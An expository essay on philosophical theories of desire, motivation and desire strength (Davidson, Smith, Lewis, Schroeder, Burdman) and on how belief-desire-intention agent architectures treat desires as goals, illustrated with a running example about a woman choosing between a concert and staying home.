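# Desires, their strength, and their treatment as goals in belief-desire-intention agents

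## Desires, goals and intentions: the basic distinctions

A desire is a state of mind that favours some action or outcome and can move a person to act. Philosophers use desires, together with beliefs, to explain what people do. Since the 1980s, designers of artificial agents have used the same vocabulary to build programs that choose their own actions, and most have treated an agent's desires as a list of goals.

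A single example can distinguish the terms. One Friday, Ana wants to go to a concert, but after a long week she also wants to stay in. She wants the concert more. She believes that it starts at eight, that seats are left, and that she cannot both go and stay in. At half past six she decides to go and buys a ticket.

Ana's beliefs are what she takes to be true. They do not determine what she does, since a neighbour with the same beliefs about the hall and the clock but no taste for music would stay at home. Ana has two desires, to go to the concert and to stay in. She cannot satisfy both on the same evening, but she is not irrational for having both. Desires also differ in strength (or degree), and her desire to go to the concert is stronger. On another Friday she might have the same two desires but want to stay in more, and so stay in.

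Once Ana has decided to go to the concert, being there is her goal, as most agent designers use the word: a desire that an agent has chosen to pursue and that has to be consistent with its other goals. Staying in is not one of her goals, though she may still want to. She also intends to go. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in holding that an intention commits the agent to acting, whereas a desire only might influence what the agent does. Ana's goal is an outcome, being in her seat at eight, and her intention commits her to a course of action that leads there, so she turns down dinner at eight and looks up the trams.

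Philosophers class both desires and intentions as pro-attitudes, which are attitudes in favour of something. Donald Davidson also applied the term to urges and felt duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) includes among them craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches, having world conquest as one's goal and wishing never to have been born, and reports a dispute over whether these are fundamentally one state of mind or many. In the narrower sense, a desire is a pro-attitude that can move an agent to act without committing the agent to acting.

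### What a desire is about

Most theories treat beliefs and desires as propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes towards a state of affairs that a sentence can describe. For example, Ana believes that the concert starts at eight, and she desires that she hear it. In ordinary speech, people often name only an object, saying that they want tea or a concert, and some philosophers hold that some or all desires are simply for objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view by asking what would satisfy such a desire. If Nora wants tea, her desire might be satisfied if she owns a cup and never drinks it, if she drinks one some day, or only if she drinks one soon. If one of these answers is right, her desire has a whole state of affairs as its content.

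Agent designers have a practical reason to favor the propositional view. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002), in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, observe that a desire to drink coffee can be represented in a program as a desire to be in a state where one has just drunk coffee, and that a designer can write this down before anyone knows which actions would bring it about. Contents in this form also have logical relations to each other. Ana's two desires conflict because the sentences that describe them cannot both be true. However, a short entry in a list of goals will often be less precise than the desire behind it. Nora would protest if her tea turned out to be stale or laced with arsenic, even though she got to drink it. People also have conditional desires, such as the desire for a beer later if one is not too tired.

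A desire differs from a belief with the same content in its direction of fit, a notion that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Suppose the hall is shut. If Ana believes it is open, her belief is mistaken and she ought to drop it. If instead she wants it to be open, she has made no mistake, and the remedy is to get somebody to unlock the door. In this respect, beliefs resemble declarative sentences and desires resemble imperatives.

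Philosophers disagree about how to interpret direction of fit. Some read it as a claim about whether a mental state ought to conform to the world or the world to the state. Others read it as a causal claim that the world tends to produce true beliefs, while desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a single state, called a "besire", could have both directions of fit, which would allow something like a belief to move a person to act without a separate desire. On all of these views, direction of fit distinguishes desires from beliefs but not from intentions, which have the same direction of fit as desires. Distinguishing desires from intentions requires the idea of commitment.

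Ana wants to hear the music for its own sake, so that desire is intrinsic. She wants the ticket only as a means of hearing it, so that desire is instrumental, and she would lose interest in tickets if the concert were free. A desire can also be both intrinsic and instrumental. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lie awake. Other things being equal, a rational person's instrumental desire is stronger when the desire it serves is stronger and when the means seems more useful. If the cellist is Ana's friend and Ana wants to be a good friend, going to hear her is an instance of being a good friend rather than a means to it, and philosophers call the desire to go a realizer desire. A plain list containing "concert" and "ticket" would not show that Ana wants the ticket for the sake of the concert.

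Desires also differ in whether they are active at a given moment. While Ana works on a spreadsheet on Tuesday, she still likes chamber music, but the liking plays no part in what she thinks or does, so it is a standing desire. It is occurrent on Friday evening, when she puts on her coat to go to a concert. An occurrent desire need not determine what she does, since her desire to stay on the sofa is also occurrent as she gets ready to leave. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real and regard the rest as dispositions to form them. But standing desires seem to explain some reactions. Nora is pleased to notice a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter because she already wanted to try new teas. In a program, the nearest counterpart to a standing desire is a stored entry that no event has yet retrieved.

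### BDI agents and their cycle

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is an artificial agent whose designers describe or build it in terms of these three attitudes. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) treat beliefs as the system's information about its environment, desires as its objectives or the priorities among them, and intentions as the course of action it has currently chosen. In their air traffic management example, controllers may ask a system to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximise runway throughput, but there may be no schedule that achieves all three.

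Georgeff, Pell and colleagues point out in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* that a belief may be the value of a variable or an entry in a database. A goal may also be a variable, and intentions may be threads in a running process, so these terms need not refer to anything like human experience. Storing goals helps an agent recover from failure. Conventional software runs each subroutine with no record of why, so it cannot recover unless a programmer wrote the recovery in. A traveller who misses her train can still get to her destination because she knows where she is and remembers where she was going.

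A BDI program repeatedly updates its beliefs, considers its options, commits to one and acts. Suppose such a program managed Ana's evening. When a message arrives that the hall has released more seats, the program revises its beliefs and then collects its options. In most systems, these come from a library of plans that a programmer wrote beforehand. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a body of steps. Buying a ticket online and queueing at the door might both qualify. The program selects one and adds it to its intentions. It then executes a single step, such as paying, and restarts the cycle so that it can update its beliefs between steps.

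*BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of the field by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, gives this order. The loop that Rao and Georgeff published starts from the options and takes in outside events after the action. At the end of the loop, the program drops the desires and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

Within the cycle, the agent uses deliberation to decide which state of affairs to bring about and means-ends reasoning to decide how. Ana deliberates when she picks the concert over the sofa, and she reasons about means when she picks the tram over the bus. Degrees of desire matter most in deliberation. The published loop includes a procedure named "deliberate" that selects some of the options, but it leaves the selection criterion to the designer.

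Georgeff and colleagues describe an experiment on how often an agent should reconsider its choices. A simulated robot moved around a grid collecting points, which appeared, vanished and changed value as it went. One version of the robot replanned at every change, while another replanned only at crucial moments. A program that never replanned did better than the constant replanner while the grid changed slowly, but rapidly became worse once the changes came fast. Georgeff concluded that a system should commit to its plans but be able to reconsider them at the right moments.

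### Desires written down as goals

Comparing the person to the program raises two questions. The first is why desires lead to action, when merely believing that a concert starts at eight can leave someone where she is. The second is what happens when a designer represents an agent's desires as a goal set, a list that either includes an item or doesn't.

Many designers take an agent's desires and its goals to be the same thing. This view can be called the "goal-equivalence assumption", though that is not an established name. When Georgeff and colleagues introduce desires, they say that people more commonly, "though somewhat loosely", call them goals. De Silva and colleagues write "goals (desires)". According to Meyer and colleagues, the first version of Rao and Georgeff's logic represented desires with an operator called GOAL, which a later paper replaced with one called DES.

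Rao and Georgeff note in a footnote to their 1995 paper that an agent can have many desires at once and that these can be mutually incompatible, unlike goals as artificial intelligence researchers define them. But Dignum and colleagues call desires "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity" because most formal treatments include either desires or goals, not both, and so do little to explain how an agent gets from desires to goals.

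The habit continues in current work. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes desires as "admissible goals" and maps them onto goals and constraints. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes designers who reuse the BDI terms to structure agents that run on large language models, but acknowledges that these models do not have beliefs or desires in the human sense.

How serious the assumption's drawbacks are depends on what "goal" means, which varies across the literature. In *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, Castelfranchi (2014) uses the word broadly, so that a desire is "just a kind of goal". Dignum and colleagues reserve it for what remains after an agent has filtered and ranked its motives, and they require that the agent's goals be jointly achievable.

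*The rationale behind the concept of goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) uses "goal" in yet another sense. In its example, Alice ranks three ways to spend a Saturday: visiting John, visiting her parents, and watching a film at home. Her goal is the top option, visiting John, and it remains her goal even when she learns that he is away. Her intention changes to the next feasible option, visiting her parents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) requires intentions to be consistent but allows desires, among which it includes goals, preferences and values, to conflict.

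Ana's Friday comes out differently under each use:

| Source | What "goal" covers | Ana's goals on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | A wide class that includes desires | The concert and staying in |
| De Silva and colleagues | States of affairs to achieve; in many languages several goals may conflict | The concert and staying in |
| Dignum and colleagues | Motives that survive filtering and are jointly achievable | The concert, once she has chosen it |
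| Governatori and colleagues | The most preferred item in a ranked chain | The concert, even if she learns that it has sold out |

If "goal" has the wide meaning, equating desires with goals is mostly a choice of vocabulary. The list includes both of Ana's desires and omits only that she wants the concert more. If "goal" means a chosen and consistent subset of her desires, the list contains only the concert, and her wish to stay in is not recorded. This matters if the hall cancels at seven. Ana still has her desire to stay in and can enjoy her evening at home. A program whose only record of her desires is the entry "concert" will drop that goal as impossible and have nothing to pursue until a new event or a programmer supplies another.

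## Why desires are thought to lead to action: Davidson and Smith

The modern version of the view that desires and beliefs together explain action comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Many of his contemporaries were convinced that a reason could not be a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even when we explain a man's kneeling by his decision to propose marriage, we are not citing the decision as a cause. Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

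### Davidson's primary reasons

In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch intentionally but did not alert the prowler intentionally. Since there is only one action, the difference cannot lie in what his finger did. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, locates the difference in the man's attitudes. He wanted to turn on the light and knew that the switch would do it, but he did not want to alert a prowler or know that he was doing so.

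Davidson called the relevant pair of attitudes a primary reason. As Ferrero explains in *Intention*, it consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind, here actions that light up the room, and a belief that this particular action, flipping this switch, is of that kind. Only the belief refers to the particular action. The man would have been just as satisfied if he had flipped the switch a second later, used his elbow or lit a lamp. Because the desire is for a kind of action, it can lead to different actions as a person's beliefs change.

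Besides urges and felt duties, Davidson's pro-attitudes include moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and social conventions, as long as they favour actions of some kind. A pro-attitude may be a lifelong trait, such as a love of children, or a momentary fancy. The person need not judge the action worthwhile. Davidson imagined a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint and never believes, even as he gives in, that it would be worth doing. In another example, James goes to church to please his mother. He may enjoy pleasing her or merely think that he ought to, and either attitude would complete the explanation of why he goes.

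Davidson sometimes used "wanting" for this whole class, so the word covers much more than "desire" in the narrow sense. Someone who visits an aunt purely from duty has a pro-attitude towards the visit but, in ordinary speech, does not want to make it.

A primary reason also makes an action intelligible, because its two parts supply the premises of a short argument. Any action that lights the room is desirable in one respect, and flipping this switch will light the room, so flipping it is desirable in one respect. The conclusion is deliberately weak, since a man with a baby asleep in the room could argue just as validly for leaving the switch alone, and he couldn't tell from either argument which consideration matters more. Davidson held that practical reasoning, in which people weigh reasons against each other, has a more complicated structure.

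### Why the reason has to be a cause

A critic of Davidson could accept everything said so far and still deny that reasons are causes. On this view, to explain an action is just to show how it fits with what the person wanted and believed.

Davidson argued that a person may have several reasons for an action and act on only one. He imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Each desire, together with the belief that poison will achieve it, makes the poisoning intelligible. But perhaps only one of them moved the poisoner, and he may be mistaken about which, especially if one motive is more flattering than the other. Saying that he did it *because* he wanted Charles out of the way therefore means more than that he wanted this and did it. Davidson argued that it also means the desire caused the action, together with the matching belief.

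Speaks notes that the main support for this step is the lack of a real alternative. Some philosophers had proposed that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson replied that the driver might have had a reason to signal but raised his arm for some other reason, so the pattern does not explain what it is to act because of a reason. An argument of this type is weaker if it overlooks an alternative, but no rival account has replaced Davidson's as the standard one.

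Opponents also objected that desires and beliefs are states, while causes are events. Davidson pointed out that people often name states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. In any case, the onset of a state is an event. A desire to eat a melon may begin when someone sees one, and the driver raises his arm when he notices that his turn is coming up.

A more serious worry is that causes seem to require laws, and nobody can state a law that leads from a desire to an action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* discusses the nearest thing to one, Davidson's truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. We can check beforehand whether the conditions of a law about falling bodies hold, but we often find out that no other desire overrode the man's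 desire for the omelette only when he starts to eat. Davidson concluded that reasons can be causes without any strict law that mentions reasons, just as a hurricane can cause a catastrophe although no law of physics is about hurricanes and catastrophes. He added that predicting action would take a quantitative calculus covering all of a person's relevant beliefs and desires, and he saw no hope of refining explanation by reasons into one.

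This limits what a primary reason can contribute to an account of graded desires. A primary reason is the pair of attitudes that caused the action, and Ferrero stresses that "primary" does not mean strongest or best. If Ana goes to the concert, her primary reason is her desire to hear the music and her belief that going is a way to hear it. The explanation leaves out her weaker desire to stay in.

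Davidson described a case in which a matching desire and belief cause a movement, but the person does not act intentionally. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could achieve this by loosening his grip. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens, though he does not choose to let go. On Davidson's account, causation by a primary reason is therefore necessary but not sufficient for intentional action. The reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. In 1963 he also thought that his account did not need intentions as separate mental states, a position he later gave up.

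### Smith's argument from goals

If a felt duty can serve as the pro-attitude in Davidson's account, perhaps a belief that one has a duty can too, and some actions would then need no desire at all. Smith (1987) set out to answer this challenge in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. The theory is named after David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

Smith's claim concerns motivating reasons, which explain what someone does, as opposed to normative reasons, which justify it. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Smith give the example of a man standing on another person's foot. He has a normative reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying put is that he wants to hurt the person and believes that this hurts. According to Smith's principle, which Sinhababu (2008) quotes in full in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, an agent has a motivating reason to φ exactly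 when there is some ψ such that she desires to ψ, believes that she would ψ if she were to φ, and puts the desire and the belief together. If Ana wants to see her friend the cellist and knows who is playing on Friday, she still has no motivating reason to buy a ticket until she connects the two.

The argument has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
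2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. To be in a state that the world has to fit is to desire something.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire. The first premise rests on the idea that explaining an action by the agent's reason means explaining it by what she was trying to achieve. The second and third rely on direction of fit. A person must drop a belief that proves false, but she need not drop a goal that she has yet to achieve, so a desire can supply the goal but a belief cannot.

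Much of the interest in this argument comes from ethics. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith lists three claims that are each attractive but hard to accept together: that moral judgements express beliefs about matters of fact; that someone who judges an action right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it; and that motivation requires both a desire and a belief, neither of which implies the other. If Ana's judgement that she ought to visit a sick uncle is only a belief, the third claim makes it puzzling how the judgement could motivate her. Smith's solution is that a rational person who believes she would want something if she were fully rational tends to acquire a desire for it. Sinhababu agrees with Smith that a desire is present whenever someone acts, but thinks Smith concedes too much to opponents of the Humean theory by allowing beliefs alone to produce a desire. On Sinhababu's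 stricter version of the theory, reasoning can change a desire only if some other desire is among its premises.

Critics have concentrated on direction of fit. Smith explained the metaphor by how beliefs and desires respond to a perception that something is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, whereas a desire that it be so tends to endure and to dispose the person to bring it about. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, grants that this is true of most beliefs and desires but gives exceptions. Hume had already observed that absence strengthens some affections and weakens others. A man may stop wanting a house by the sea once he has moved inland and no longer sees one. Other desires persist while their object is present, such as a contented person's desire to remain as she is. Petersson, who defends the belief-desire model, concludes that "direction of fit" does not explain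 how beliefs and desires differ. His exceptions weaken Smith's argument because a tendency that holds of most desires cannot establish a conclusion about every motivating reason. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in *Mind*, which had published Smith's paper the same year, also found that his arguments did not settle the dispute in the Humeans' favour.

A simpler reason for caution about the conclusion is that, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* observes, philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any motivational state, and the Humean theory then follows naturally. Smith's second and third premises together make having a goal a case of desiring, so anyone who accepts them has already agreed that whatever supplies an agent's purpose is a desire. This could be an appetite, a felt duty or a settled intention, since intentions have the same direction of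 fit as desires. The argument supports the claim that motivation requires some pro-attitude, but it does not show that a person who visits her aunt from duty secretly longs to go.

Smith uses "goal" more broadly than agent designers usually do. On Friday Ana has a motivating reason to stay in and another to go out, so she has two goals in Smith's sense. Dignum and colleagues would allow her only one. If "goal" is used their way, Smith's first premise is false, because Ana still has a motivating reason to stay in after she has decided against it. Smith's argument therefore doesn't support designers who equate an agent's desires with a consistent set of goals.

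### Defining desire by what it disposes people to do

If direction of fit is too loose to distinguish desires from beliefs, a Humean can drop the metaphor and speak directly of dispositions, as Smith himself sometimes recommended. The simplest proposal is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter and does not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Smith with a clear statement of the improved version:

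*To desire that p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about that p.*

The reference to belief rules out the stutterer, who is not choosing a means to anything. It also allows for desires that nobody acts on. If Janet craves a mango but has none in the house and does not feel up to going to the shops, she is still disposed to get one, and would if it were more convenient. Somebody who is asleep, or who wants something else more, can also have the disposition.

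On this definition, desires lead to action because a state that did not dispose someone to act would not be a desire. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, defends an explanation of this type against Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who argue that a desire for an end cannot by itself explain why someone is moved to take the means. In their view, explaining why thirst moves a man to put a coin in a vending machine requires a faculty of practical reason that responds to norms independent of his desires. Finlay replies that to desire a drink just is to be motivated towards having one, which consists in mental activity aimed at making it happen. If a man's thirst set off no such activity, he would lack the desire for a drink rather than a separate faculty.

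This answer may seem too easy, like saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble. Davidson raised this point in 1963 and denied that desires are just dispositions to do what they give reasons for. People also recognise a desire by, for example, how the person feels and what else she does. The main evidence against defining desires as dispositions to act comes from cases where only these signs or only the disposition is present.

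#### Dispositions without desire

Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, and his nerves dispose him to serve that way. He is therefore disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, though he very much wants to avoid one.

Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, have responded by defining desires by their function instead of a disposition. On this view, desires are the states whose job is to produce actions that satisfy them, just as a heart's job is to pump blood even if the heart is failing. A belief about serving does not have the job of producing double faults, so the nervous player has no desire to double-fault. This account handles both Stampe's case and desires that never produce any action. It is a weaker reply to philosophers who think that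 a belief about what is good can move people without help from a desire, since causing action could be part of that belief's job too. A Humean would have to show separately that beliefs never have this job.

Warren Quinn's 1993 example is harder to dismiss as a malfunction. A man is in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not do this in order to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his behaviour is not a reflex, since he will enter a room if he believes it contains radios, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. By the dispositional definition, he desires that radios be on.

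Smithies and Weiss hold that Quinn's man has no desire to turn on radios. They start from Quinn's verdict that the man's state gives him no reason to turn one on. If he asked himself why he was doing it, he would find nothing to say in its favour. They argue that since desires do give people reasons, his state is not a desire. He lacks any feeling of attraction to having the radios on, and Smithies and Weiss conclude that desires give us reasons only because they dispose us to such feelings.

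A Humean can resist the step from reasons to desires. Quinn asked whether the state makes the man's behaviour sensible, but Smith's theory concerns motivating reasons, which only have to explain the behaviour. Davidson's paint drinker has a yen to drink paint. He sees nothing worthwhile in doing so either, yet few people would deny that he wants to. The radio man, however, has no such yen. A BDI program would do much of what he does if it had a one-step plan to turn on a radio, triggered by the belief that the radio is off. Whether to call the radio man's state a desire depends on whether we use the word only to explain behaviour or also to make sense of it from the agent's point of view. The dispositional definition serves only the first purpose.

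#### Desires without dispositions

Other examples, however, suggest that a being can have desires without being able to act on them. Galen Strawson imagined beings who care a great deal about the weather but have never been able to act. They are pleased when the sun comes out and dismayed when it does not, and they seem to want sunshine. He thought some real people with neurological injuries might be in a similar condition.

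The appeal to functions helps with the injured people, whose desires could still have the function of producing action even if damage prevents them from doing so. It does not help with beings who never had a capacity for action, because nothing in them could have acquired that function. Nor can a defender of the dispositional definition easily reply that these beings *would* act if they believed that some action would bring out the sun, because to suppose that they could act is to suppose that they were creatures of another kind. And if the definition requires only that they take every action they believe to be effective, they meet it trivially for rain as well as for sunshine, since there are no such actions.

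People who can act also seem to want things that no action could bring about. Someone may wish that she had never been born, or that pi were a rational number. Timothy Schroeder adds a more ordinary case, a desire that a committee decide in one's favour *regardless of what one does*. An applicant who won the decision by lobbying would not get what she wanted.

One reply is that these are wishes, not desires. This is plausible enough for pi, since people ordinarily say they wish the past or the facts of mathematics were different, not that they want them to be. But the applicant's attitude differs from other desires only in what it is about. If the only reason to call it a wish is that it does not dispose her to act, the reply relies on the definition it is meant to defend. David Wall argues instead that people have dispositions to act even in these cases, although reasonable people are unlikely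 to act on them. A person who became convinced that pressing a button would make pi rational might well press it. This answer works better for pi than for the applicant, because pressing a button to get what she wants would frustrate her desire.

### Rival accounts of what a desire is

If a disposition to act is not enough for a desire, and some desires come without one, then perhaps something else is essential to desire and action is one of its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several theories built on this idea.

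Strawson's weather-lovers suggest that pleasure is the essential feature of desire. On this theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. The theory implies that the radio man, who is indifferent to whether the radios play, does not desire that they play, which matches intuition. Its main difficulty is that pleasure seems to be a result of desire. Nora enjoys her tea because she wanted tea, and if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the desire must be distinct from the pleasure. A pleasure theorist can answer that a disposition to feel pleasure is also distinct from the feeling, but then the desire explains the pleasure only in the way that solubility explains dissolving.

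Other philosophers identify desire with a view about what is good. On the strongest version, which may go back to Socrates, to desire something is to believe that it is good. David Lewis argued that this conflicts with decision theory, the mathematical account of how a rational agent's beliefs and preferences fit together. To see the conflict in a simplified example, let A be the proposition that Ana goes to the concert and G the proposition that her going would be good. Let V(A) be how much she desires A and P(G) how likely she thinks G is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If desiring something is believing to some degree that it is good, then V(A) = P(G) whatever evidence she has.

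Suppose that A and G are independent, that each has a probability of 0.5, and that V(A) is also 0.5. A reliable friend tells Ana that at least one of them is true. This rules out the case in which both are false, which had a probability of 0.25, so P(G) rises to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. But V(A) stays at 0.5, because in Lewis's framework it is the value of A on the supposition that A is true, and that supposition already implies that at least one of the two is true. The news changes her belief in G but not her desire for A, so the two cannot always be equal.

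Some philosophers have answered Lewis by reformulating the thesis within decision theory. Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid his argument by treating desire as an *appearance* of goodness rather than a belief. Someone can believe that an early night would be good without it seeming good to her, and Stampe would say that she then does not want one. Animals pose a problem for this family of theories, because rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat.

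On T. M. Scanlon's attention-based account, a person has a desire if the thought of something keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that she keeps noticing considerations in its favour. This fits Ana at her desk on Friday afternoon, who thinks of another reason to go every time she glances at the clock. Scanlon offered this as a sufficient condition, not a complete theory. A complete theory would need to explain why attention to reasons, in particular, matters. A football fan who wants her team to win also notices scores, newspapers and strangers discussing the match. None of these is a reason for the team to win, but her interest in them seems just as much a part of her desire.

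Schroeder, building on Fred Dretske, looked to neuroscience instead. He argues that a single brain structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, lies behind the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts that we associate with desire. Carolyn Morillo had made a similar proposal and identified the activity of this system with pleasure. Schroeder identifies it with a form of unconscious learning, in which rewards strengthen the responses that led to them. In his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning. He is probably right, against Morillo, that the system's activity causes pleasure and is not pleasure itself, because rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without involving the system. But his theory implies that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling glad when the sun shone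 or being inclined to do anything about it, provided that it learned in the right way. Many readers will feel that such a creature does not want sunny days. Schroeder can reply that science sometimes corrects our concepts, as when chemists told people that water is H₂O. That comparison is more convincing to people who already accept that the brain sciences can decide what "desire" refers to, which is part of what his critics dispute.

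### A typical role or a defining one

Each of these theories singles out one feature, and each faces counterexamples in which a creature has the feature without seeming to desire anything, or seems to desire something without having the feature. Holistic theories avoid this by requiring only enough of a group of features. A creature that wants something typically does what it thinks will bring that thing about, is pleased at the prospect, tends to think the thing good, and keeps noticing whatever is relevant to it. In the functionalist form, associated with Lewis, a desire is an inner state that plays enough of these causal roles. In the interpretationist form, associated with Davidson's later work, a creature has a desire if it behaves in enough of these ways for others to make sense of it as having one.

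The holistic approach handles the examples fairly well. The tennis player who dreads a double fault has almost nothing on the list except the disposition. Strawson's beings lack the action but have nearly everything else. The radio man counts as a poor or borderline case of desire, which roughly matches how people react to him. But the approach is vague, because nobody has said how many features are enough or whether some count for more than others. Sinhababu is more specific about which features are essential. In his account, a desire necessarily motivates action when combined with a suitable belief about means, and necessarily brings pleasure when the person vividly imagines satisfying it, but its effect on attention is contingent. This excludes the radio man without giving up the Humean theory. Strawson's beings meet the first condition only because they have no beliefs about means for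 their desires to combine with.

Desires in the ordinary sense typically lead to action, then, but they can't be defined as dispositions to act. This typical link is enough for Davidson, whose explanation of the light switch requires only that a pro-attitude caused the action, not that it had to. It also gives a more informative answer to the original question than the definition did. If wanting a drink merely tends to send people to the kitchen, then citing the desire identifies which of several possible causes sent someone there. A disposition to act defines "desire" only in the technical sense of any state that motivates, because philosophers have chosen to use the word that way.

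Most BDI programs implement little more than the action-related part of this role. A stored goal makes the program select plans expected to achieve it, but causes no pleasure or dismay. A functionalist might still count this as a minimal kind of desire, but it leaves out other ways a desire can show. On the Friday Ana goes to the concert, her wish to stay in produces no action, but it still shows in her reluctance to put on her coat and in how good the sofa looks from the hall. Adding that she is disposed to stay would not help, because she is also disposed to go, and a definition of what it is to have a desire does not specify how much she wants either.

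## What makes one desire stronger than another

On the Friday that Ana goes to the concert, she is disposed both to go and to stay in. The usual account of strength is the motivational account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, one desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent is disposed to act on it rather than on the other when she believes that a separate action would satisfy each desire and that she cannot satisfy both.

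Each condition excludes a misleading case. If Ana thinks the concert has sold out, she will stay at home however much she wants to hear it. If she could listen to it live from her sofa, doing so would not show whether she wanted more to hear it or to stay at home. And if a tram strike meant a long walk to the hall, staying in might only show how much she dislikes walking. The account also allows for ties. If Nora wants two identical tins of tea equally, she will still pick one up.

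### The law of desire

Philosophers also state this idea as a generalisation about behaviour, called the law of desire. A rough version in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (Burdman, 2025) is that someone who desires two incompatible things will, other things being equal, pursue the one she desires more strongly, if she acts at all. People rely on something like this law in everyday explanations. If Martha drives three hours to see Maia briefly, her friends will say that she wanted to see Maia very badly.

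The law may be empty. If "the stronger desire" is defined as the one a person acts on, then the law means only that people act on the desires they act on, and Martha's friends have explained nothing. Some economists deliberately accept a similar definition. In revealed preference theory, an agent's preferences merely represent her choices or dispositions to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them.

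Burdman gives two reasons why we cannot simply infer a desire's strength from behaviour. First, a desire may have some strength but never lead to action because the person always acts on a stronger one. Second, in an example Burdman takes from Alfred Mele, lightning leaves a man permanently unable to attempt anything, yet there is still a fact about which of his desires was stronger when it struck. Mele himself proposes, roughly, that the strength of a motivational state lies in how it causally contributes to producing an attempt. A causal power can exist without being exercised, just as a rope has a breaking strain before anyone hangs a weight on it.

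This gives the law some content, but testing it requires evidence of strength other than the choice it is supposed to explain. Suppose Ana set an alarm for the hour when tickets went on sale and has rearranged her week around the concert. If she then stayed in, with nothing in her way, that would count against the law. A defender could still reply that her wish to stay in had grown since the afternoon, or that something else was not equal. Davidson's truism about the acorn omelette has the same problem. The law is therefore testable only to the extent that we can say beforehand what has to be equal. Burdman points out that the law's critics also rely on judgements about how strong people's desires are.

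### A steady desire with varying effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a parent who wants a child, Cecilia, to do well to raise a different problem. The parent may be more ready to act for Cecilia's benefit in a good mood than in a low one, when wide awake than when sleepy, and when the benefit would come at once rather than in a month. The desire's effectiveness in influencing action therefore varies, but it seems unlikely that the parent cares less about Cecilia at midnight than at noon.

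A defender of the motivational account can answer that "all else is equal" already covers mood and sleep, but must then say which state of the person counts, because tiredness affects desires differently and can change their order. A tired parent becomes less ready to help with homework and more ready to go to bed. The defender would naturally choose a calm and rested state, on the ground that people's actions then better reflect what they want. That reason assumes that a desire has a strength apart from the parent's readiness to act at any given moment, which is what the account was meant to explain. Averaging over many occasions avoids choosing a state, but it implies that a parent who works nights for a year cares less that year.

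Feelings are also an unreliable measure of a desire's strength. The thought of a dog biting Cecilia may horrify the parent, while the thought of her catching chickenpox does not, even if the parent judges the two harms to be about equally bad. The response to chickenpox seems to be weaker because people expect children to catch it. A theory that equates strength with felt response therefore has the same difficulty. Theories that identify desire with a form of learning, or with a cluster of features, handle such cases better. They do not reduce a desire's strength to any single observable effect, so they can hold that a strong desire sometimes has the effects of a weak one.

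### Burdman's five dimensions

Burdman argues that people have several properties in mind, rather than a single one, when they call a desire strong. He discusses five: felt intensity, valuation, motivational force, persistence and recurrence. He limits the claim to intrinsic desires because the strength of an instrumental desire raises further questions.

Felt intensity is most prominent in appetites such as hunger and sexual desire, but it is an unreliable guide to strength. Someone who crosses the street to buy groceries wants to cross, and it is not clear that this feels like anything. A psychiatrist may feel intensely attracted to a patient but have stronger desires to do right and to keep her career, even though she hardly feels them. Burdman also describes his wish to see his daughter again, which is one of his strongest but stays in the background while he writes because he is confident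 that he will see her. If he came to doubt it, that change in belief would make him feel desperate.

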